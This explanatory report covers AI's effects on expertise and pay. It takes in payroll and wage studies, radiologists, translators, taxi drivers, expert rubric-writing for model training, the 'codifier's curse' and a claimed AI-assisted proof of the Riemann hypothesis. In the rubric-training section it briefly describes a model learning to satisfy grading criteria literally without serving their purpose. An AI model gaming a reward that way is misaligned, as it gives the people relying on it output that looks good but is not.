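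Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Hospitals could similarly schedule some procedures without AI, though those patients might get worse care. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would have been no worse off. Without AI, the inexperienced doctors, who need the practice most, would have missed polyps in about 8 more patients out of every 100.

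## Wages and jobs in occupations exposed to AI

If experts add little to a system that outperforms them, employers should eventually hire fewer of them or pay them less. Economists have looked for signs of this in payroll records and government surveys since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So far they have found more change among early-career workers than among experts.

### Fewer beginners

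*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. The August 2026 revision follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist. Its main measure of exposure comes from an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated the tasks in official job descriptions.

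Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, instead of the 110 there would have been if these jobs had grown as fast as the others. This shortfall of 19% was up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

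The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs left or lost them no more often than before. This fits Ide's model of lost apprenticeship.

Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude distinguish requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Using these records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. This link weakened with age, and for workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mainly ask for help.

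Base pay growth differed only slightly between more and less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data only on base salaries, which exclude bonuses, commissions and shares. These extras are largest in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but among older new recruits, starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. Starting pay is probably the better guide to what experience is worth now, because firms are slow to change the pay of people they already employ.

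### What counts as a tacit job

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces the codified knowledge that beginners bring from college and complements the tacit knowledge of senior staff. To test this, they scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge, but their paper describes two different scoring methods. In the main text, the codified index is based on the schooling a job requires, and the tacit index on required experience and on-the-job training, each with some further job characteristics. In the appendix, a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge, based on ADP's descriptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then averaged the scores for each occupation and classified it as high or low on each kind by comparing it with the average for all workers. The chart of their results appears to use the appendix's scores.

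Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. After controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the first pattern is no longer statistically significant, but the second remains significant.

This is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because the scores depend on what the language model learnt to label as tacit. The model's instructions gave mathematics, law and medicine as examples of codified knowledge, and construction, leadership, counselling and customer service as examples of tacit knowledge. Jobs in building and care may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population. The instructions also listed handling complaints as tacit, but customer support is one of the occupations where employment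 of young people has fallen. An AI assistant also learnt the best support workers' habits from chat logs, so a job can count as tacit on this scale even though machines can learn much of it.

In Autor and Thompson's model, employment in an occupation tends to grow when the work comes to require less expertise, so job growth does not mean that workers' knowledge is worth more.

### Other explanations for the gap

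Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not show how much of the change AI caused. Education is the most serious complication. Without adjustment, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates cuts this gap to 9 points. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same control cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

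Either figure could be closer to the truth. The smaller one is better if graduates had a bad few years for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points came before November 2022 and reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 came later. A return to normal would have ended once that gain was reversed, but the decline continued for more than three years.

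The payroll sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The results were similar for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differed for education, health care and public administration, where the survey showed exposed young workers doing better than unexposed ones. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses.

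Evidence from comparisons within the same firm has also become less certain. In the first version of the study, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 11% relative to other jobs at the same firm. The same method, applied to newer data with corrected occupation codes, gives a relative decline of about 5%, which is no longer statistically significant. The decline is still about 12% for the second most exposed group.

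Remote work is another possible explanation for weak junior hiring in exposed occupations, because many of these jobs can be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI and weak junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work shrank.

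### The price of a year of school and a year of experience

Levy Yeyati and colleagues, in whose model AI makes schooling less valuable and practice more valuable, studied wages instead of jobs, using 655,919 hourly pay records from 2018 to June 2026 in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes lawyers, software developers and financial managers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes waiters, truck drivers and construction labourers. The exposure measure dates from 2021 and compares the abilities a job requires with what AI could do then.

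Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling or experience, and whether that amount changed differently in exposed and unexposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Comparing the two groups removes changes that affected everyone. They also compared people within the same occupation, so the results do not depend on lawyers earning more than waiters.

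Before ChatGPT, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 log points more pay in exposed occupations (for small differences, a log point is almost the same as 1%). Afterwards, the figure was 6.9 log points. In unexposed occupations, it stayed at 1.7. The estimated fall in exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones is 0.55 log points, about 7% of the original 7.5.

The change for experience depended on how much a worker already had. An extra year became worth 0.26 log points more for people with three years' experience and 0.12 less for people with twenty-five. The effect crossed zero at about 18 years. This does not mean that people with more than 18 years' experience lost out to beginners. It means that each further year added less to the lead they already had, as simple arithmetic on the published estimates shows:

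| Years of experience | Change in the value of one more year | Change in pay relative to a beginner | Change in a college graduate's pay relative to unexposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31 | 0 | −5.9 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.9 | −5.1 |
| 10 | +0.14 | +2.3 | −3.7 |
| 18 | 0.00 | +2.8 | −3.1 |
| 25 | −0.12 | +2.4 | −3.5 |
| 35 | −0.29 | +0.3 | −5.6 |

All figures are in log points, and those in the last two columns are approximate. A worker with 25 years' experience gained 2.4 points relative to a beginner with the same schooling, only slightly less than a worker with 18 years' experience did.

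The last column starts from Levy Yeyati and colleagues' estimate that a college graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earns 3.2 log points less than if pay there had followed pay in unexposed occupations. By this calculation, graduates' relative pay fell at every career stage, and it fell least in mid-career. The pay advantage of experience grew mainly because beginners' relative pay fell further. In the worked example of their model, by contrast, the pay for tacit knowledge itself rose. Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not treat the general fall as a test of the model, because AI could raise or lower average pay in an occupation for other reasons.

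### Why experience is only a proxy

The survey does not record what workers know, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues use potential experience, which is age minus years of schooling minus six, as a proxy for tacit knowledge. A 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling has 18 years of potential experience, whether she spent them in one trade, in three, or partly out of work. People also learn codified knowledge on the job, and they earn more with age partly because they have found employers who suit them. Years of schooling are an equally crude measure of codified knowledge, since a medical degree includes a good deal of supervised practice.

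The falling value of late-career experience is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that tacit knowledge has become more valuable, because people should have the most tacit knowledge late in their careers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues attribute the fall to routines that became outdated along with the old tools. That is plausible, but the survey provides no way to separate this explanation from a fall in the value of tacit knowledge itself. The premium for long experience would also shrink if AI had begun to supply some of what veterans know.

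The late-career result is also less certain. Pay at 25 years' experience was already showing signs of drifting before ChatGPT, and with a more flexible experience curve, the effect was close to zero at 25 years and clearly negative only at 30 to 35. With the exposure ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, the early-career rise is much weaker, but the return to schooling still falls by 0.42 log points.

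The evidence for a fall in the return to schooling also has a weakness, because the survey does not record exact pay above a cap, which until 2023 was $2,884.61 a week, or about $150,000 a year. The cap affects 11.5% of workers in exposed occupations and 0.7% in unexposed ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat such a worker's pay as being at least the cap and estimate the rest statistically. In April 2023, the Census Bureau began phasing in a system that assigns every top earner in a given month the same average value. The estimated fall shrank from 0.55 log points to 0.09 when they took those values at face value, but was 0.53 when they applied the old cap to every year. The second check is fairer because it treats the years before and after ChatGPT alike.

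### Where the two studies agree and clash

In both studies, beginners in exposed occupations fared worse than people with some experience after ChatGPT was released. Davis, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. According to the Dallas Express, he found that exposure was associated with weaker wage growth in occupations where experienced people earn little more than newcomers, and that the pay premium for experience was rising in exposed occupations. Pay in computer systems design, one of the most exposed industries, rose by 16.7%.

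Estimates of the effect on pay differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure, while the estimates of Levy Yeyati and colleagues imply that graduates in exposed jobs lost several percent in pay. The payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues cover mostly larger firms and leave out bonuses and commissions, which could account for some of the difference. The mix of people hired may also have changed. If firms now hire only the most promising beginners, average starting pay may not fall even if a beginner of the same ability is worth less to them than before.

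The two studies' findings on late careers conflict less than they seem to, because the payroll study counts jobs and the survey study estimates how much pay rises with an additional year. A firm can keep all its 55-year-olds while paying them a smaller premium over its 45-year-olds. Neither study shows that experienced workers in general are losing their jobs to AI, or that their unwritten skill is earning a large new premium.

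Other researchers have found no effect or the opposite effect. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish administrative records. Many workers had adopted chatbots, but the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 1% in the period studied. Gains for some workers could cancel losses for others, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, but the Danish result makes large effects on whole occupations unlikely in those years. Absawy used the same American survey as Levy Yeyati and colleagues and found that the education premium had risen. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think the new treatment of top earners explains part of the disagreement, because it mechanically raised the recorded pay of highly educated people in exposed jobs.

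### Exposure is not parity

None of these researchers measured what happens after AI matches experts. An exposure score shows that AI could help with a job's tasks or has some of the abilities the job requires. Software developers and lawyers score high, but in July 2026, after the period these data cover, the best AI system still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The data therefore cover the period when AI is still approaching parity with experts. Under either of the two arguments about tacit knowledge, the premium for experience should rise during this period. It should last if machines supply codified knowledge but never acquire tacit knowledge, and collapse if they acquire it later. A survey from this period cannot show whether that collapse will follow.

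Occupations where machines already do a central task about as well as people are a closer test, though there are few of them and each has its own complications.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. He was roughly right about reading images, since the chest X-ray system that Agarwal and colleagues tested was more accurate than most of the radiologists in their study. But radiologists' jobs and pay have grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and that their number has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been advertised for more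 than 60 days.

Part of the explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. They also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. An older population also needs more scans. But the law matters at least as much. Medicare and Medicaid, the government insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that trusted the machine completely would still need a radiologist's signature, so radiologists' salaries do not show how much their judgement adds.

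The technology has also saved less time than one might expect. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow down radiologists, who have to check which findings are real. Hospitals that use AI this way need at least as many radiologist hours as before.

Breast radiologists' pay could change quickly if AI systems began to read scans alone. Wendie Berg, a breast imaging specialist, thinks "dramatic shifts in compensation" are possible, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026). Employers have recently moved many breast radiologists to pay based mainly on the volume of work they bill. If AI took over routine mammograms, that volume would drop, however good the radiologists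 were at reading difficult ones.

The shortage extends to radiologic technologists, who take the images. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. Their median pay there is about $142,000, and the job does not require a bachelor's degree. Technologists have to position patients who may be frail or in pain, which no image-reading system does. If AI made readings cheaper and doctors ordered more scans as a result, demand for technologists would rise.

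### Translators

Nobody needs a licence to translate most documents, so translators have had less protection. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025, *Lost in translation*) compared American local labour markets after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010 and found that translator employment declined where more people used it. According to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times column on FT中文网, translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, with most of the fall in the past five years, and their typical wages have fallen behind those of the workforce as a whole.

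The release of ChatGPT sped this up for freelancers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which translators on an online platform completed fewer jobs and earned less on average after the release, while web developers completed more and earned more. The review also reports that AI reduced translation work most in the high-volume and lower-quality parts of the market, although some research on freelancers in general found losses among the highly rated too.

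The number of translation workers in China rose 0.9% in a year, to about 6.87 million, but the industry's output shrank in 2025. These figures come from Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, and are reported in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). By his figures, machines alone now produce nearly 30% of translations, and people correct a machine's draft for about another 40%. The output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so the market as a whole may have grown while the part that pays translators shrank.

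虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describes a translator with her own company who recalls charging 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for high-end written work in 2017. The usual rate is now 150 to 200 yuan or less. She has moved into medical interpreting, where a full day for a direct client can pay 8,000 yuan, and her company earns 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, nearly what it did before the pandemic. Newcomers fare much worse, because agencies offer them 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters to correct machine drafts, and clients who still want a person choose someone with years of experience. The article is based on interviews with only four translators, and the pandemic also hurt interpreters, but the account fits Ide's worry about lost apprenticeship.

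Clients pay the specialist for skills that are still scarce. She can handle a live medical meeting, keep its contents confidential and notice when a term is wrong, and a mistake in any of these would cost them far more than her fee. For ordinary documents, a small gain in quality over the machine is worth little, so the price of human translation falls towards the machine's. Translators who correct machine drafts describe receiving fragments to fix instead of whole texts, which can take more work than translating from scratch (*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, 2026). Interpreters who keep their jobs can face worse conditions. Staff at the American company LanguageLine Solutions report heavier workloads and erratic schedules in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026).

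### Taxi drivers

London's black-cab drivers must memorise some 25,000 streets, usually over three or four years, to pass a test called the Knowledge. Satellite navigation made this skill unnecessary for finding an address, and apps such as Uber let drivers who lack it collect passengers. According to Transport for London's licensing figures, the number of black-cab drivers fell from about 25,000 in 2014 to fewer than 18,000 in 2024, while the number of licensed minicab drivers, who do not need the Knowledge, rose from about 65,000 to more than 100,000.

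Berger, Chen and Frey estimated in 2018 that Uber's arrival in a US city lowered the earnings of employed taxi drivers by about 10% relative to other cities but did not reduce the number of these drivers. This resembles the fall in inventory clerks' pay after computers took over the expert part of their work.

The navigation systems calculate routes from maps and traffic data, so the drivers' skill stopped being scarce even though the systems never learned it from them. But Uber also changed how passengers find drivers and avoided many American cities' limits on the number of taxis. Black cabs kept the exclusive legal right to pick up passengers who hail them in the street, so their fares reflect that right as well as whatever the Knowledge is still worth.

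## The market for experts' judgement

AI developers use specialised recruiting companies to hire lawyers, doctors and engineers, who write tasks for AI models, set the criteria for grading the answers and correct mistakes. The makers of satellite navigation, by contrast, did not have to pay London's cab drivers for the Knowledge. The prices AI developers pay for expertise are evidence about what models still lack.

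### How an unwritten standard becomes a training signal

AI developers used to rely heavily on asking people which of two answers was better. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work and reported in *You Could Be Next* (2026) that it produced chatbots that sounded clever but were unreliable. Models improved more at programming, where a computer can check whether code runs and the model can learn by trial and error. Few other professions have such tests, so developers began paying professionals to write them, usually as rubrics, each listing what a good answer to one particular task contains.

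As an invented example, suppose a developer hires an experienced property lawyer.

1. She writes a task. A bakery owner wants to know whether to sign a ten-year lease, and the lawyer supplies the lease and a surveyor's report.
2. She reads a memo that the model wrote in reply. It lists 25 risks in the order of the lease's clauses. She dislikes it at once and has to work out why. The owner would be personally liable for the rent if the bakery failed, and the memo mentions this only on page four.
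3. She turns her dislike into criteria with points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The first paragraph warns that the owner would be personally liable for the rent | 5 |
| The memo connects the tenant's duty to make repairs with the leaking roof in the surveyor's report | 4 |
| The memo proposes wording that would limit the owner's liability | 3 |
| The memo includes risks too small to affect the decision | −3 |

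4. The model writes many more memos, and a second model marks each one against the rubric. The memo with 25 risks mentions the roof and proposes wording, so it scores 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. A shorter memo opens with the liability and proposes wording but misses the roof, so it scores 8.
5. If the average score is 6, training makes memos like the second more likely and memos like the first less likely.

The lawyer's general standard is roughly that a memo should start with whatever would change the client's decision. She never wrote that down, and her rubric applies only to this bakery. But if thousands of rubrics from many lawyers reward the same habit in different cases, the model can learn the habit even if no one has stated it.

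The method misses whatever the lawyer does not notice or cannot express as a criterion. A model can also learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria without serving their purpose, for example by opening every memo with a warning about personal liability.

Experts also write ideal answers, which the industry calls golden outputs, and sometimes describe every step towards an answer as if the model were thinking it through. Some developers want only tasks that their model fails, so the experts have to find them. In the most elaborate projects, teams of bankers or consultants spend days writing a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts for an imaginary company, and other teams then write tasks set in that company. These files supply some of the context that employees normally pick up from colleagues.

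The same approach works for standards shared by a whole profession. Journalists who train models judge whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*.

### What the market pays

The job site AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that recruiting platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, 3,988 open roles stated a rate. The table gives the median rate on the best-paying and worst-paying platform for each field:

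| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

The gaps are wide partly because some platforms hire in poorer countries. Even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, lists higher individual offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics. A year earlier, the platform Surge AI had offered as much as $1,000 an hour to start-up chief executives and venture capitalists, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.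 These are all advertised rates, which do not show how many hours of work people get.

Mercor is one of the largest recruiters. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its 2025 valuation. Foody (2026) wrote in the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. But Dzieza reported earlier that year that about 30,000 worked on the platform each week. Even if that number had since grown tenfold, only 6% of the network would be working in a given week.

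In late 2025, Mercor paid out more than $1.5 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $350 a week each, or seven hours' work at $50 an hour. The payout and headcount figures are some months apart, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that most of these people work part-time.

Foody, Mercor's chief executive, also claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He argues that a model lacks information about how a particular company does things, so every company will need experts to train and test its AI agents. This is a sales argument, but it has some force because companies' habits differ and keep changing. The valuation shows that investors expect Mercor to make money, but it does not show that experts will.

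### Two readings of high pay

High pay is good evidence that models still lack something. Developers have models that produce text for almost nothing, so they would not pay a lawyer $141 an hour for criteria that a model could write as well. Rules against using AI for this work support the same conclusion. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. But developers have another reason for such rules, since models trained on AI-generated data can gradually get worse.

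High pay for experts does not show that their knowledge will keep its price, because a developer can reuse the material it buys. If it buys 1,000 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, it spends $400,000. Spread over 10 million legal questions, that is 4 cents each. The developer can therefore afford a high hourly rate even if the lawyer's contribution improves each answer only slightly, and it does not need to pay again for knowledge the model has learned.

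Dzieza gives the example of a worker with a master's degree in linguistics who had steady work for a year writing tasks that models failed. By late 2025 the models were finding the right papers even on obscure theories and languages, and he went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at most. His colleagues had the same experience, and the project ended. When he looked for another, he found requests for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers, but none for linguists. Five months later he was still out of work.

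The way developers buy data also makes the work unstable. A developer whose model is weak at chemistry, for example, might order a batch of data from chemists, then pause the project to test whether the data helped. It may then order more, ask for something different or stop. A former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya started a well-paid Mercor project that paused after two days and was soon cancelled. A later project was almost the same but harder, and paid $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew and pay fell as projects went on. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in an essay excerpted by Longreads that companies hired and fired her on seven projects in less than three months.

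Pay also fell for simpler work. Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16, which is below California's minimum wage. Mercor told Dzieza that its projects are contract work that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Some workers do well, including a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month. Interviews with 30 workers cannot show how common each experience is.

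Pressure on workers can reduce the quality of what developers buy. Mercor cut one retail specialist's time for each task from eight hours to three and a half, and she began asking chatbots to help her write the tasks, so some of the work bought as human judgement came from chatbots.

Both readings of high pay can be right, because the market can grow while the price of each kind of knowledge falls, as long as developers keep moving on to new fields. More buyers would give experts more chances to sell the same knowledge. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor wants to sell to developers in Asia, including Chinese ones. Several years of pay records for one narrow specialty would be the best evidence of whether the price of its knowledge falls.

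### Why experts sell anyway

Catalini and colleagues call this problem the codifier's curse: experts produce the data that automates their own work. In their model, the stock of knowledge that machines can use grows in two ways:

growth = δ(A + K)(N + M) + βN

A is public knowledge and K is the private knowledge that companies hold. N is the time people spend on work that needs judgement, such as checking AI output, and M is the time they spend on routine work. The first term is ordinary research, which builds on existing knowledge, and δ measures how productive it is. The second term is knowledge that companies capture from experts as they work, and β measures how much of that work computers record and learn from.

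Experts earn a premium for handling unusual cases. But once an expert's solution to such a case is recorded, the next model can learn from it, so less of the work that justifies the premium remains.

Experts as a group would do better to refuse, but each of them gains by selling. Suppose Anna and Ben are tax advisers with the same knowledge, and each expects to earn $500,000 over the next five years. A developer offers each of them $80,000 for their rubrics. Each sale improves the developer's system, which costs both advisers $60,000 in lost fees. The table shows what each would earn in thousands of dollars, with Anna's earnings first:

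| | Ben refuses | Ben sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna refuses** | 500, 500 | 440, 520 |
| **Anna sells** | 520, 440 | 460, 460 |

Anna and Ben are each $20,000 better off selling, whatever the other does. So both sell, and each ends up with $40,000 less than if both had refused.

The fee can be much lower in a large profession. Suppose there are 10,000 advisers and each sale costs every one of them $6. A seller loses only $6 from her own sale, so a fee of $1,000 is very attractive. If all 10,000 sell, each receives $1,000 and loses $60,000.

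The outcome is different if one expert's data is enough and further sales add nothing. If the first sale cost Anna and Ben $120,000 each, neither would want to make it for an $80,000 fee. They could both refuse as long as they trusted each other. Thousands of strangers in different countries cannot rely on such trust, and an expert who thinks someone else will sell may as well take the money first. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that if one expert refuses, a competitor will sell.

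The people who sell their judgement may also have little to lose. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates and full-time employees looking for extra income. A laid-off copywriter has no salary left to lose to AI, so the practitioners who still have one bear most of the loss.

The curse depends on the machine replacing the expert. If a better system raised demand for Anna's advice, each sale would help both advisers. The curse also weakens if experts can bargain together. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that professions risk a race to the bottom in which each worker sells before someone else offers a lower price, and that they may need organisations like unions that own the data collectively. Confidentiality agreements make organising harder, because workers are not allowed to tell even their colleagues which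 client they are working for.

### Expertise capture inside firms

Experts who work for data companies at least know that they are selling something. Inside a firm, expertise capture can happen as a by-product of using an AI assistant. In Ekelhart and colleagues' example of the support worker who rewrites a reply, the correction passes from a log entry to an approved example, then to an adjustment to the model and finally into a successor assistant. At each stage it gets harder to identify or remove the worker's contribution:

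| Form of the contribution | Tracing it to the worker | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry and its copies | Easy if each copy carries the worker's name | Possible, but hidden copies may remain |
| Summary, profile or other item that software derived from the log | Often difficult, because it may combine several people's work | Someone can delete the item but not easily separate one person's part |
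| Adjustment to the model | Needs separate training records, and even then gives only an estimate | Needs retraining, or methods that come with no guarantee |
| Successor system | Needs unbroken records across every earlier system | Deleting the original may change nothing |

A worker's contribution stops being a separate item once training mixes its influence with that of everyone else's examples. Some companies put the adjustments from training in an add-on module, which they can delete as a whole but cannot divide by worker. A later model that learns from the first one's answers may never have seen the worker's text. Deleting logs after 90 days does not undo the training if a company trained a model on them in the second week.

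When a worker leaves a company, she keeps her skill but loses access to the prompts, examples and notes she built up there, which the company continues to use. Professionals have always taken their methods with them in their heads and personal notes, but now part of the method stays behind by default. The worker does not have a clear claim to all of it, because the company paid for the work, and her colleagues, its clients and its procedures helped her develop her judgement.

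Ekelhart and colleagues propose that firms record each person's contributions as they are made, store general lessons separately from confidential cases, and have a procedure for dividing the material when someone leaves. For example, an assistant's memory could store the rule "offer a payment plan before a refund" apart from the customer's name and debt, so that a departing worker could take the rule with her. They do not know whether software can make this separation reliably. The right to data portability in European law lets people transfer personal data they gave to one organisation to another, but it does not cover what a system inferred from that data.

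### Workers who withhold what they know

Workers who expect to lose from having their knowledge captured can withhold it. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. In the study, 61 professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing each handled a simulated problem from their own field, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. They explained their reasoning and answered questions from simulated colleagues, and a language model turned the material into reusable instructions. The researchers then asked permission to put the instructions in a company repository. They told a randomly chosen half of the participants that AI systems would use the instructions, and the other half that human professionals would.

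Of the 30 people in the AI group, 23 (77%) agreed to share, compared with 30 of 31 (97%) in the human group. The difference is statistically significant but rests on only eight refusals, seven in the AI group and one in the human group. Those who agreed shared similar kinds of material in both groups. Five people in the AI group mentioned fears of replacement without prompting, compared with one in the human group. People in the AI group were also more likely to say that credit, and the right to correct or withdraw their contributions, would make them more willing to share.

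The participants earned $10 for about an hour's work on an imaginary company's problem. In a real job they would have more to lose, but might find it harder to refuse their employer. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a working paper by Cullen, Li and Li as evidence that workers begin to withhold knowledge when they expect it to be used against them. According to Song and colleagues, Cullen, Li and Li combined worker surveys with a field experiment and modelled how collective ownership of data could encourage workers to share.

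Refusal protects only knowledge that few people have. If 23% of workers refuse, each deciding independently, the chance that three workers who know the same thing all refuse is about 1%. An engineer who is the only person who understands an old machine is in a much stronger position. Workers may also have to give up a useful AI assistant to avoid teaching it. Even giving it up does not help if the company records their work directly, as Meta has done by logging employees' keystrokes to train AI agents.

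### Who keeps the value

| Arrangement | What the expert gets | Who controls the resulting system |
|---|---|---|
| Contract work through a data company | A fee for each hour | The AI developer |
| Correcting an assistant at work | The usual salary | The employer or the assistant's supplier |
| Withholding | Continued scarcity, until someone else shares the knowledge | Nobody, because there is no system |
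| Worker-controlled store of prompts and examples | Access to them in the next job | The worker, but only for material that the firm can separate |
| Collective ownership | A share that the group negotiates | The group, or a developer under licence |

The last two arrangements are still mostly proposals. In the first arrangement, the data company also keeps the difference between what the developer pays and what the expert receives. Neither the developer nor the employer necessarily keeps the gain for long. If all 10,000 tax advisers in the example sold their knowledge, they would receive $10 million in total and lose $600 million in fees. If only one developer had a good system, it could charge nearly as much as the advisers used to and keep most of the $600 million. If several developers had bought similar rubrics, competition would push the price down towards the cost of computing, and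 most of the $600 million would stay with the people who need tax advice.

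## Recent discoveries and what the experts contributed

Experts can sell their judgement because they recognise a good answer when they see one. In research nobody has the answer yet, so tacit knowledge ought to keep its value longest there. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. For each problem, we can ask who chose it, who supplied the key idea, who checked the result and who can explain it.

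### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays close to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and computer code, with no conventional paper.

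Alpöge chose the problem long before he had an AI system to work with. In a passage of the note quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he recalls secretly planning as a student to attempt the hypothesis decades later. He therefore tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he and Claude both contributed to the key idea. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov that settles the corresponding question for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points by building a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 points, or 100 if each point is a tenfold zero. Repeated zeros show up in a polynomial's derivatives,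 but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which had blocked the method.

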